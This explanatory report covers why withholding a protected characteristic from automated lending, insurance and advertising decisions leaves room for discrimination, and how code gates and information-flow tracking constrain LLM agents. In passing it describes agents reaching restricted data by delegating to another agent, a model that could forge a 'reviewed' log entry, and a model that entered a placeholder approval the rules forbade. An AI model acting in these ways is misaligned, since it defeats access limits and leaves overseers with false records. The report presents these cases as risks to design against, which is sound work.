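*D*(*a*₁, *x*) = *f*(*x*) = *D*(*a*₂, *x*).

If someone changes "female" to "male" in the sex field of Maria's file and changes nothing else, the decision cannot change. This follows from how the lender built the system, so it holds for any model, and the lender doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

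A language model can give different scores to the same text, so the decision becomes *f*(*x*, *r*), where *r* stands for the random choices made while the model writes its reply. As long as those choices do not depend on *a*, Maria's chance of approval stays the same whatever the sex field contains.

Computer security researchers call this property noninterference. They use it to check that secret data, such as a password, cannot influence what an outsider sees. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) applies it to discrimination by treating the protected characteristic as the secret and the decision as the visible result.

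A program can receive a characteristic and still keep it from affecting a particular result. The German government publishes a program of about 1,500 lines that employers can use to calculate wage tax. It also calculates church tax, so its 35 inputs include the employee's religion. A programming error could let religion affect the wage tax, and there are far too many combinations of inputs to test them all. Teuber and Beckert used Joana, a tool that traces how information moves through a program, to show that religion could not affect the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023.

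They leave it to future work to extend such tools to learned models. A lender that sends the word "female" to a language model therefore cannot use Joana to show that the word has no effect. Withholding the word is a much simpler way to ensure that it has none.

The equation compares two files with the same *x*, but *x* may depend on *a*. For example, a man would be unlikely to write that he had returned from maternity leave. If *b* stands for everything else about the applicant, then *x* = *g*(*a*, *b*), and the decision is *f*(*g*(*a*, *b*)). Changing *a* can therefore change the decision by changing *x*, even though the program withholds the sex field.

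Teuber and Beckert illustrate this with an invented car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more. The insurer cannot observe aggressiveness, so it uses engine power instead. Aggressiveness runs from 0 to 1, and gender is coded as 0 or 1. Engine power equals 3 times gender plus 8 times aggressiveness, and the insurer adds a surcharge when it exceeds about 5.6. A driver with an aggressiveness of 0.5 has an engine power of 4 and pays no surcharge if their gender is coded 0. If it is coded 1, the same driver has an engine power of 7 and pays the surcharge. The insurer's program never receives gender, yet 36 percent of drivers would get a different result if their gender were different.

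In the same example, the insurer could remove the difference by also giving the program each customer's gender, so that it could subtract gender's effect on engine power. But the program would then use gender directly, which the law may forbid.

Teuber and Beckert prove that noninterference would also guarantee equal approval rates for women and men if *x* were statistically independent of sex. Real loan files are unlikely to meet that condition, because income often differs between the sexes. Teuber and Beckert worry that engineers will use a proof of noninterference as a "seal" on their software without explaining its assumptions, so they recommend publishing the assumptions with the proof. Their own work illustrates the need for this, because they withdrew another version, which lets the characteristic count in listed exceptions, after another researcher, Marco Favier, found a counterexample.

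### How the characteristic gets back in

The guarantee also depends on the lender knowing what *x* contains. Ordinary engineering mistakes can put the excluded field back into *x*, often under another name.

A protected characteristic commonly reaches the model through a join, which combines tables that share a key such as a customer number. Suppose the lender wants to add each applicant's savings balance, which it keeps in a separate customer table. If a programmer applies the allowlist before joining the tables, every column of the customer table can reach the model, including sex. The allowlist therefore has to be the last step before the data is sent. Even then, a column that the allowlist permits can reveal sex. If the balance comes from an account that the lender once offered only to women, a filled-in balance identifies the customer as a woman.

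A score from another department can also carry the characteristic. Suppose the marketing team calculated a "loyalty score" from age, sex and purchases, and the lender adds that score to the allowlist. The equation still holds because the score is part of *x*, but it no longer rules out an effect of sex on the decision. Changing Maria's sex in the customer database would change her score, which could change the decision.

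To catch this, the lender has to know where each field came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FORGE that could help, although it was built to stop agents from leaking confidential data. FORGE records which items may have influenced which others. If an item is sensitive, FORGE treats everything that depends on it as sensitive too, through any number of steps. If the lender labeled the sex field as sensitive, the label would pass to the loyalty score and then to the loan request, and FORGE would block the request before it reached the model.

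This works only if the records of influence are complete. If an employee calculated the loyalty score in a spreadsheet in 2019 and uploaded the result, no program recorded that the calculation used sex. The labels can also spread too far, since a field inherits the labels of every item that may have influenced it. Someone then has to decide which labeled fields are harmless.

An agent can find the characteristic even when the request leaves it out. Maria's application number might let an agent open her full customer record or search the lender's mailbox for her emails. The lender therefore has to apply the allowlist to what each tool returns, as well as to the first request. Palumbo and colleagues let the operator block every tool call that no rule permits, which is the same principle as an allowlist.

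Permissions that cover each step separately can still let a combination of steps reveal a protected characteristic. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that access control usually ignores what an agent has done before, and that one agent can obtain restricted information by delegating a task to another. For example, a loan agent with no access to the sex column could ask a marketing agent for a summary of the customer and receive "a working mother in her thirties". Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each step against all the steps that led to it, across all of a firm's agents, but they have not tested this experimentally.

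Totals and averages can also reveal a protected characteristic. Suppose the lender lets an agent count female applicants for monthly reports. The agent could ask how many applicants with Maria's application number are women, and the answer, 1, would reveal her sex. Miyamoto and colleagues' labels would allow this query because it uses sex only inside a total. Their rate of zero violations does not cover this kind of inference.

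Stored conversations are easy to overlook because they are not part of the loan file. If Maria used the lender's chat assistant to fill in her application, and the same assistant later assesses it, the text the model receives may still include everything she said in that chat.

In *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) simulated a hiring agent that used GPT-4.1 and remembered which candidates each recruiter had previously shortlisted. In one test, they gave it ten men and ten women for each job and measured men's share of the ranking, giving more weight to higher places. Before the agent used its memory to reorder the candidates, men's share was 53 percent for recruiters who had previously chosen men and 52 percent for those who had chosen women. Afterward, the shares were 58 and 40 percent.

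The agent also used its memory to write search instructions, and 60.5 percent of these mentioned a gender preference, although the simulated recruiters had never stated one. Removing explicit signs of gender from the memories and the candidates' biographies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and words such as "actress" and "husband" remained.

The lender's simplest protection is to start every assessment with an empty history. If the model needs some of the history, code can select that part. In a design by Handschuh and colleagues, rules determine which stored statements the model receives at each step, and the system records which ones it sent. They have demonstrated the design but have not measured how well it works.

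The lender has the least control when the model belongs to a supplier. Suppose the lender sends Maria's income, debts and requested amount to a credit-scoring company, along with her name and address so that the company can find her records. The company may add its own data, and the lender may not know whether those data include her sex or a score calculated from it. The lender's log shows only what the lender sent. To say that the model did not receive Maria's sex, the lender would need the company's full list of inputs and an account of how the company calculated each one.

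## What do authority limits and required steps add?

Besides using an allowlist to control what reaches the model, the lender can write code that acts on the model's answer. This code limits which decisions the system can issue, and it can make sure that a person looks at some of them first. It does not keep Maria's sex out of the model's calculation.

Handschuh and colleagues call this arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model suggests an action, and the program around it carries it out, refuses it, or passes the case to a person. After a refusal, the model receives the reason and can try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The program can also limit the model's options in advance. For example, a lender that offers loans at only three interest rates can give the model those three and reject any other answer.

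### Three checks on Maria's application

Suppose the lender adds three checks. The first is an authority limit of $15,000, above which the system may not decide without a person. The other two are required-step gates, which block a decision until the log records that a named step has taken place. One requires a loan officer to review the file before any refusal goes out, and the other requires the refusal to include specific reason codes.

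```
before the lender issues any decision:
    if the amount is above 15,000 and no senior officer has approved the decision:
        hold it and send the file to a senior officer
    if the decision is a refusal and the log shows no human review of it:
        hold it and send the file to a loan officer
    if the decision is a refusal and its reason codes fail the reason check:
        hold it and tell the loan officer what is wrong
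    if no check has held the decision:
        issue it
```

Maria is applying for $10,000, which is under the limit. Suppose the model gives her a score of 58, below the lender's cut-off of 65, and proposes a refusal with the reason code "Other". The second check finds no human review and sends the file to a loan officer, who is in a hurry and signs. The third check then rejects "Other" as too vague.

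The officer changes the code to "monthly debts too high for income", which the program can check against the file. Maria pays $500 a month toward her debts from a monthly income of about $4,170, or 12 percent. The lender's limit is 40 percent, so the program rejects this reason too. The officer now has to find a reason that is true of Maria's file or approve the loan.

In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a program that accepted only specific codes supported by a field in the file would also have blocked the vague "Other" refusals and the unfounded mentions of credit history.

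Code should compare an amount with a limit, even though a model would usually get it right. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested whether open models could apply a rule about dates of birth to sanctions alerts, which are possible matches between a bank's customer and a person on a sanctions list. The models were right in 98 to 99 percent of alerts. A program makes the same comparison without error, and the paper concludes that the models were too inaccurate for a step that decides whether a listed person gets through screening.

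### Making the checks hold

The second check does not work if the model itself can write "reviewed by a loan officer" in the log. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent tries to take. The program accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. The lender's record of a review should therefore come from the officer's own login.

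Each approval in NOMOS also works only once, so an agent that has used a customer's "yes" for one change needs another for the next. Similarly, an officer's review of Maria's application in March should not count as approval for refusing a new application in June.

The wording of a rule matters when a field is blank. The rule "Refuse only if the review field contains an officer's name" would then block a refusal, while "Do not refuse if the review field says 'missing'" would allow it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form for confirmations and authorizations.

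The lender also has to decide what happens when the model gives no usable answer. Handschuh and colleagues found a system whose code recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model acting as judge. They recommend ranking the possible outcomes from loosest to strictest, taking the strictest verdict from any source, and treating a missing answer as a reason for caution. In one hackathon project that did this, an agent had to decide which of 500 synthetic invoices to pay, 300 of which it should have rejected. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. The combination also held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On another set, which the team ran before adding some of the checks, the combination let through 29 of 600 bad invoices.

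A lender can't assume that refusal is the safest outcome because it is the strictest, since refusing a creditworthy applicant does harm. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using the pattern in such cases. For Maria, the cautious outcome is to hold the decision for a person.

The loan officer needs an allowlist too. If the officer's screen shows the full file, the sex field that the lender kept from the model enters the decision through the officer.

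With these three checks, nobody looks at small loans that the model approves. If the model approves men with weak finances more readily than women with similar finances, the bias would show up in those approvals. The sanctions study similarly recommends that people check a sample of the alerts the model dismissed, since people will look at the alerts it passed on anyway.

A lower limit sends more files to people, and those files can take longer than average to review. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives an example in which people keep 20 percent of the cases, but those cases had always taken twice as long as the average, so people keep 40 percent of the original work. If each of these cases also takes 50 percent longer than before, the figure rises to 60 percent. If a lender sends its officers more files than they have time to review, they may sign files without reviewing them.

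### An experiment with banking decisions

In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, compared a written policy alone with the same policy backed by code. They generated 300 synthetic cases, divided equally among credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions checks, money-laundering reviews and reviews of concentrated risk. Each case had an amount, a risk score from 0 to 1, a measure of the file's completeness, and up to five warning flags. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline, and explain its choice.

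In the first version, the policy was only in the prompt. The second version added gates in code that settled some cases by fixed thresholds, such as escalating any case above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7 and deferring any case whose file was less than 15 percent complete. Most gates ran before the model, which never received the cases they settled. One ran afterward and overrode the model's decision if the file was less than 30 percent complete. Other code generated three candidate decisions for each remaining case and sent back explanations that were too short or repetitive.

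A deferral is useful only if it tells a human reviewer what is missing and what would settle the case. One of the model's deferrals began, "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation." The researchers used a checklist of words and phrases to score each deferral, looking for features such as a mention of a specific flag or a conditional sentence. They counted a deferral as empty if it scored too low on either detail or explanation.

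They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every decision is right and 0 if the decisions are no better than chance. They then removed information from the files and repeated the test.

| | Normal files, policy only | Normal files, with gates | Incomplete files, policy only | Incomplete files, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty deferrals | 27% | 7% | 45% | 9% |
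| Accuracy coefficient | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Correct decisions | 42% | 91% | 33% | 39% |

On the normal files, gates settled 33 percent of the cases.

The jump in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the reference answers also came from rules. For example, the reference answer was to decline a case with a risk score above 0.85 and to approve one below 0.3. Code that applies thresholds is good at reproducing such answers. The experiment therefore shows that code can apply a bank's rules more consistently than this model did, but not that an experienced banker would find the decisions better.

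It is also unclear which part of the code produced the improvement. Correct decisions rose by 49 percentage points, but the gates settled only 33 percent of cases, so they could account for at most 33 of those points. The rest may come from choosing among three candidates. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González removed the components one at a time, but they did not report accuracy for those runs, only results on explanations and the stability of decisions.

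The model's own explanations did not improve. When a gate deferred a case, the program filled in a template with the exact figure, the threshold and what would resolve the case. The researchers gave every such deferral a perfect score without applying the checklist. Among the deferrals the model still wrote itself, about 41 percent were empty, compared with 27 percent when it had only the policy. The model rarely deferred normal files when it had only the policy, so these percentages rest on few cases. The drop from 27 to 7 percent was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), although the drop for incomplete files was.

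The templates are still a real benefit because the code uses them to report accurately why it acted. A reviewer who reads that a file is 11 percent complete, that the minimum is 15 percent, and that more documents would settle the case can act on that information.

With incomplete files, even the version with gates got only 39 percent of decisions right. But the researchers had set the reference answers before removing information from the files, so a sensible deferral could count as an error.

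For a lender trying to keep sex out of its decisions, the most relevant result may come from a smaller test that reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk but left every number the same. These edits changed 33 percent of decisions when the model had only the policy, and 26 percent when the gates were added. Gates that read only numbers give the same result either way, so the changes came from the cases left to the model, about 39 percent of which flipped. A model that reacts this strongly to wording could also react to a sentence about maternity leave.

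### Turning a written policy into checks

The Santander researchers wrote their gates by hand. A lender with a long credit policy might want a program to write them, and Yu and colleagues built one. They tested it on a benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline and a retailer. An agent reads the company's policy, talks to a simulated customer, and uses tools to change bookings or orders. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google.

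In the airline test, the checks reduced the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. In the retail test, they reduced it from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The researchers measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, because using the enforced rules to count violations would have been circular. The agent's most common violation was making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation.

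Part of the improvement depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" from the customer counts as approval for several changes the agent announced together, the airline figure falls from 36.8 to 2.6 percent and the retail figure from 13.6 to 5.3 percent.

In both tests, the agent completed a larger share of its tasks without breaking a rule, which matters because a program could also reduce violations by stopping the agent from doing anything. In the airline test, that share rose from 32 to 48 percent, even though the agent made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. In the retail test, the share rose from 41 to 48 percent and the number of changes barely fell, but the retail gain almost disappears under the more lenient reading of "yes".

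A language model read each clause of the policy five times and proposed rules, using a fixed list of conditions that a person had prepared. Ordinary code then tested whether each proposed rule could work, repaired or rejected the faulty ones, and kept those that appeared in most of the five readings. This reduced 79 proposals to 10 rules for the airline and 53 to 5 for the retailer, mostly by merging duplicates.

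Many of the proposals were faulty in ways that had nothing to do with misunderstanding the policy.

| Structural defect | Airline (of 79) | Retail (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on information the tool does not receive | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
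| The rule applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. That included the two tools that perform the login, so no customer could have logged in. Removing those two tools from the rule fixed the problem.

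A lender could easily make the same mistake. If its policy reads "no one may act on a refusal until a loan officer has reviewed the file", a program enforcing it might block the tool that opens the file for review, leaving the refusal pending indefinitely.

The researchers ran a new extraction with all the tests switched off. Eight of the 14 airline rules it produced could not work, and neither could 3 of the 5 retail rules. A stronger commercial model also wrote unworkable rules. One would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer logged in, although the airline system had no login tool.

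These tests check whether a rule can function, but not whether it matches the policy. At a third company, a simulated telecom, the policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The program produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. The rule passed every structural test. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. A lender can likewise run a new rule on last year's loan files to see which decisions it would have stopped.

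Replay doesn't catch everything. One airline rule blocked changes to the cheapest tickets. The policy forbade changing the flights on those tickets but allowed cabin upgrades, and the rule refused at least four such upgrades. Comparing the automatic rules with the hand-written ones did not reveal the error because both sets contained it.

The program gives no error message when it misses a clause entirely. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that had never become rules. Yu and colleagues store the policy sentence with each rule, so it is practical for a lawyer to mark every sentence in the policy that has no rule.

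### When a model does as well without the rules

Newer models can follow a clear set of rules very well. Canale tested three of them on 300 invented company projects, each of which had to pass five or six reviews by departments such as legal, security and procurement. For each review, the model had to decide whether the project could go ahead, list the problems and required actions, quote its evidence and stay within its authority.

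The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made the right decision in all 1,694 reviews that Canale could score. Its full record was correct in 95 percent of those reviews, and 77 percent of projects had no errors in any review. A simple rule program scored 100 percent on all three measures. All of Gemini's errors were in how it quoted evidence, often just the order of two values, and a more forgiving comparison raised its scores to 99 percent of reviews and 95 percent of projects. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made the right decision in 98 and 95 percent of reviews, respectively, but completed only 42 and 25 percent of projects without an error.

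The rule program's perfect score was close to guaranteed because it received the facts in structured form and was scored against the same rules it applied. In a real company, a person or another system first has to extract the facts from contracts and emails, which a rule program cannot do alone.

Gemini's perfect decisions also came from a system that included an authority check. The model asked 864 times for permission to approve a project with conditions. The check rejected 466 of those requests, for example because the model had included a problem that nobody was allowed to waive. When DeepSeek had to submit a final answer, it once entered a placeholder approval for a project that the rules required it to refuse.

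Handschuh and colleagues also report cases where adding rules did not improve accuracy. They had a model conduct intake interviews under a written protocol. In interviews of up to 48 questions, the model reached the right decision in at least 58 of 60 conversations with the protocol in its prompt, and in all 60 when rules controlled the process. The difference became clear only in longer interviews. Without the rules, the model was right in 39 of 60 conversations with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96.

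In a simple review of five documents, a strong model alone was right every time, at less than half the cost and in a third of the time. In another test, a small model alone extracted 60 percent of values correctly, but only 45 percent when a rule required an exact quotation for each value, because the rule rejected some correct ones.

A second model can sometimes serve as a gate too. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check each of the airline agent's changes, the agent completed about as many tasks as with the coded rules, but each conversation took 74 percent longer. When a small local model did the checking, the agent was less reliable than with the rules.

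Maria's lender has only three checks, so a strong model with those checks in its prompt would probably follow them nearly every time. Code is useful when that isn't enough because a refusal must never go out without a review, and the lender can use the log to show afterward that none did. Such a log is more valuable where the law requires reasons or human review. If the lender only wanted more accurate credit decisions, these experiments would give it little reason to add gates.

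### What a gate cannot check

A gate checks what the system does and whether the required steps took place, but not why the model preferred one applicant to another. Suppose a man applies with the same income, debts and loan amount as Maria, and his letter says he needs a car for his new job. The model gives him 67 and Maria 58, because her letter mentions maternity leave. His loan is under the limit, so the lender approves it automatically. Maria's refusal goes to an officer, who reviews it and gives the reason "amount requested too high for income". If the lender's guidelines treat $10,000 as high for someone earning $50,000, that reason is true of both files, but nobody asked for a reason to approve him. The log shows every required step in order, and only a comparison of the two files would reveal that the applicants were treated differently.

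A gate also cannot act on an option the model never proposed. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, point out that rules at the end of a process do not govern which options the model proposes or leaves out. The model might suggest a smaller loan to the man when his request is too high, but propose refusing Maria. Both proposals could pass the lender's checks. To prevent this, the lender could use its own code to work out the possible loans for each applicant, so that the officer sees the same range of options for both.

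Code also enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. In 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations settled with Massachusetts over practices that included automatically refusing applicants without a green card. Maria's lender might decide, without considering sex, to refuse everyone who has been out of work for more than three months in the past two years. A model given this policy only in its prompt might sometimes overlook it or make an exception for maternity leave. The code would refuse Maria and every other applicant with a gap like hers, each time with a recorded review and a specific, accurate reason.

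## How can other information bring the excluded characteristic back?

The lender's allowlist keeps the sex field from the model, but Maria's postcode, income and letter still reach it. A model can use such inputs to reproduce much of the effect of a characteristic it never receives. This can happen without bad faith or a programming error, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows.

### Two postcodes

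Suppose an insurer's customers belong to two groups. Customers in group A cost an average of $100 a year in claims, and customers in group B cost $200. The insurer covers two postcodes with equal numbers of customers. Group A makes up 80 percent of customers in the first postcode and 20 percent in the second. Postcode itself doesn't affect claims, so each group's average is the same in both postcodes.

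The law forbids the insurer to use the group, so it fits a model to past claims with the postcode as the only input. The most accurate prediction the model can make is the average cost in each postcode:

- First postcode: 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $200 = $120
- Second postcode: 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $200 = $180

If the insurer charges each customer the predicted cost, people in the second postcode pay $60 more, even though moving between the postcodes would not change anyone's claims. The table compares these premiums with what the insurer would charge if the model received both postcode and group, or neither.

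| Customer | Expected claims | Premium with group and postcode | Premium with postcode only | Premium with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, first postcode | $100 | $100 | $120 | $150 |
| Group A, second postcode | $100 | $100 | $180 | $150 |
| Group B, first postcode | $200 | $200 | $120 | $150 |
| Group B, second postcode | $200 | $200 | $180 | $150 |
| Average for group A | $100 | $100 | $132 | $150 |
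| Average for group B | $200 | $200 | $168 | $150 |

Excluding group membership shrinks the average difference between the groups from $100 to $36. The more separately the groups live, the more of the difference remains. If *s* is the larger group's share of each postcode, the remaining difference is $100 × (2*s* − 1)². It would be $64 if each group made up 90 percent of one postcode, and zero if both postcodes were evenly mixed.

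A paired test that changed only the group would find nothing, and the insurer could truthfully say that the group was not supplied.

### Why the effect moves to other inputs

The same thing happens with any number of inputs. Let *a* be 0 for group A and 1 for group B, let *x* be 0 for the first postcode and 1 for the second, and suppose the expected cost is

*α* + *βa* + *γx*.

Here *β* is the effect of the group and *γ* is the effect of the postcode itself. If the model receives only *x*, the best it can do is to replace *a* with its average value at each *x*. Suppose that average rises by *δ* between the first postcode and the second. The model then gives the postcode a weight of

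*γ* + *βδ*.

In the example, *γ* is 0, *β* is $100 and *δ* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the postcode gets a weight of $60, all of which comes from the group. When a firm removes an input that helps with the prediction, the weights on the inputs correlated with it change to include its effect, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

Under this formula, the remaining inputs absorb nothing from the excluded characteristic if it has no connection with the outcome in the data (*β* is zero) or no connection with those inputs (*δ* is zero).

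If the outcome in the data is itself biased, *β* measures that bias. Had the British medical school deleted sex from the applications, its program would still have been built to reproduce the same biased admissions decisions, using whatever else the files contained.

A firm can create such a bias just by choosing what to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. People with an immigrant background may be poorer on average, live farther from work and be late more often because of traffic, even if they do the job better than their colleagues. A model fitted to that definition would rate people higher based on any input that shows they live nearby.

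Biased outcomes and proxies seem to do the most damage together. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven well-known datasets by removing some of the disadvantaged group's records, changing some of its good outcomes to bad ones, or making the proxies stronger or weaker. They tested the models on unaltered data. Missing records did less harm than researchers usually assume, but proxies combined with falsified outcomes could do far more.

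The lender has not fitted a language model to its own past loans, but the model can still connect a place with a group through its training text. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the neighborhood's racial makeup affected decisions.

### One revealing input or many weak ones

A first name usually reveals a person's sex by itself. Other inputs reveal it only in combination, as the sites in a person's browsing history might. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, calls a single input linked to a protected characteristic a "simple" proxy and a set of inputs that together are linked to it a "complex" proxy.

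A few weak clues can together reveal an excluded characteristic. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and some detail in the file is twice as common among women as among men. An applicant with that detail has a 67 percent chance of being a woman. Each further clue of the same strength doubles the odds. With five clues the odds are 32 to 1, or 97 percent, and with ten they are 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 percent. This assumes that the clues are independent of one another within each sex. Real clues overlap, so the odds would rise more slowly.

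A lawyer reading the allowlist would notice "first name" but would have no reason to question any of the ten weak clues. Removing one would hardly help, since the other nine together still give odds of 512 to 1.

An input can also reveal a protected characteristic for only a few people. Sharma describes a yes-or-no field that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. An employment status of "on maternity leave" comes close to this. Most women's files would not contain it, so it would correlate only weakly with sex across all applicants. But an applicant who has this status is almost certainly a woman, and a flexible model can treat the few applicants who have it differently from everyone else.

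### Inputs with their own relevance

The insurer's postcode is purely a proxy, because it predicts claims only by indicating group membership. Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition that requires this of any proxy.

Inputs in a real file are rarely this simple. Suppose the second postcode also has busier roads, which add $20 a year to every customer's claims there. The model's price is now $120 in the first postcode and $200 in the second. The roads account for $20 of the $80 difference and the group for $60, but the model contains only the total. The insurer can separate the two parts only if it has recorded which group each past customer belonged to.

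Maria's income is at the other end of the range. It may differ by sex, but it bears directly on whether she can afford the payments. Credit scores clearly differ between demographic groups too, but Sharma reports that practitioners agree that using them is not disparate treatment. The length of an applicant's credit history is harder to place because it helps predict repayment but also indicates roughly how old the applicant is.

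Sharma objects to the Federal Reserve's definition because it makes whether an input counts as a proxy depend on what is being predicted. A postcode might count as a proxy when an insurer predicts claims but not when a shop predicts delivery times, although it reveals the same amount about the customer in both cases. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find out which inputs reveal a person's group. But a firm that wants to know whether it has a good reason to use an input has to ask what the input is supposed to predict.

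### A lender that excluded sensitive attributes

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (posted July 2026), Alcarva tested how much inequality remains in real loan files after a lender removes sensitive attributes. The study used 20,000 applications to a southern European digital lender, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year.

Alcarva measured the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the comparison group's rate. A simple model (a logistic regression) that used no sensitive attributes had a ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group defined by both ethnicity and economic position. At that ratio, a lender that approved 60 percent of the comparison group would approve about 40 percent of the disadvantaged group.

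A neural network predicted defaults better than the simple model but had a worse ratio, 0.58. Alcarva measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The AUC was 0.734 for the simple model and 0.792 for the neural network, and guessing would score 0.5. A neural network can combine inputs in ways that a simple model can't, so it probably picks up more complex proxies. It can also make better use of legitimate information that differs between the groups, and we can't tell from these ratios which of the two explains the worse result.

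The same caution applies to the ratio of 0.67. The disadvantaged group is partly defined by its economic position, so some of the gap probably reflects lower incomes rather than a stand-in for ethnicity. But even among applicants who were good risks, the simple model's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

Alcarva then tried to reduce the gap. Reweighing, which gives some past cases more influence than others during fitting to balance outcomes across groups, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model when a second model can guess the group from its output, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still well above the simple model's.

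With both methods, developers need the sensitive attributes to fit the model, but not to score a new applicant. So this lender could have brought the disadvantaged group's approval rate much closer to that of other applicants, with a modest loss of accuracy, but only by using the information it had excluded.

### Meta's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook removed demographic inputs from an advertising tool after a lawsuit, and outside researchers measured the effect. The tool, Lookalike Audiences, takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, employment and credit ads. This version did not consider users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views,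 school, political views, romantic interests or zip code, but it still used their online behavior.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions. They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varying the share of men from list to list, and gave the same lists to both versions. They ran an ordinary ad for Google's search engine to each resulting audience and recorded who saw it.

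When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2 percent of those who saw it through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99 percent and over 95 percent, respectively. The two tools also reached audiences of similar age. From a list of people aged 18 to 24, both reached people with an average age of about 22.

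Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated how many people from large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina each audience included. A Special Ad audience built from 10,000 Black voters included about 62 percent of the Black list and 12 percent of the white list. The Lookalike audience included 61 percent of the Black list and 16 percent of the white list. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most people in the audiences were on neither list.

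They also tried the tool as an employer might, by building a Special Ad audience from about 11,000 Facebook employees and showing it a job ad. Men made up 88 percent of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent, compared with 15 percent for the random-number audience.

Facebook's tool did not use the excluded fields, but what people did online was enough to find others of the same sex and age. This is the case of many weak clues, here far more than ten. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not think that Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement.

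The exclusion also covered only the tool that builds the audience. Facebook's delivery system then decides which members of that audience see a given ad. When Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different job ads to one roughly gender-balanced Special Ad audience, 72 percent of the people who saw the supermarket ad were women, and 66 percent of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were men. A firm that removes a characteristic from one model has to ask the same questions about the next model in the process.

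The 2019 settlement had specified what information the tool could receive, but the US government later sued Meta over its housing ads. The US Department of Justice called the suit its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement on June 27, 2022, according to the department's case page. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. It also had to build a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees housing ads. In January 2023, Meta and the department agreed on numerical targets for the system's results, and an outside reviewer has since reported on whether Meta meets them.

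### The Dutch student-grant checks

Handwritten rules can contain proxies, just as learned models can. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used a short set of handwritten rules to look for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while actually living with their parents. The rules used the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, but not migration background.

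*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), sets out the whole calculation. DUO assigned points to each combination of age and distance, with a small adjustment in some cases for how long the student had been registered away from home. It then multiplied the result by a factor for education, from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

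An 18-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lives less than a kilometer from home gets 100 points from the table. Multiplying by 1.2 makes 120, which is in the highest risk category. A 22-year-old university student who has moved more than 50 kilometers away gets 15 points, and multiplying by 0.8 makes 12, which is very low risk.

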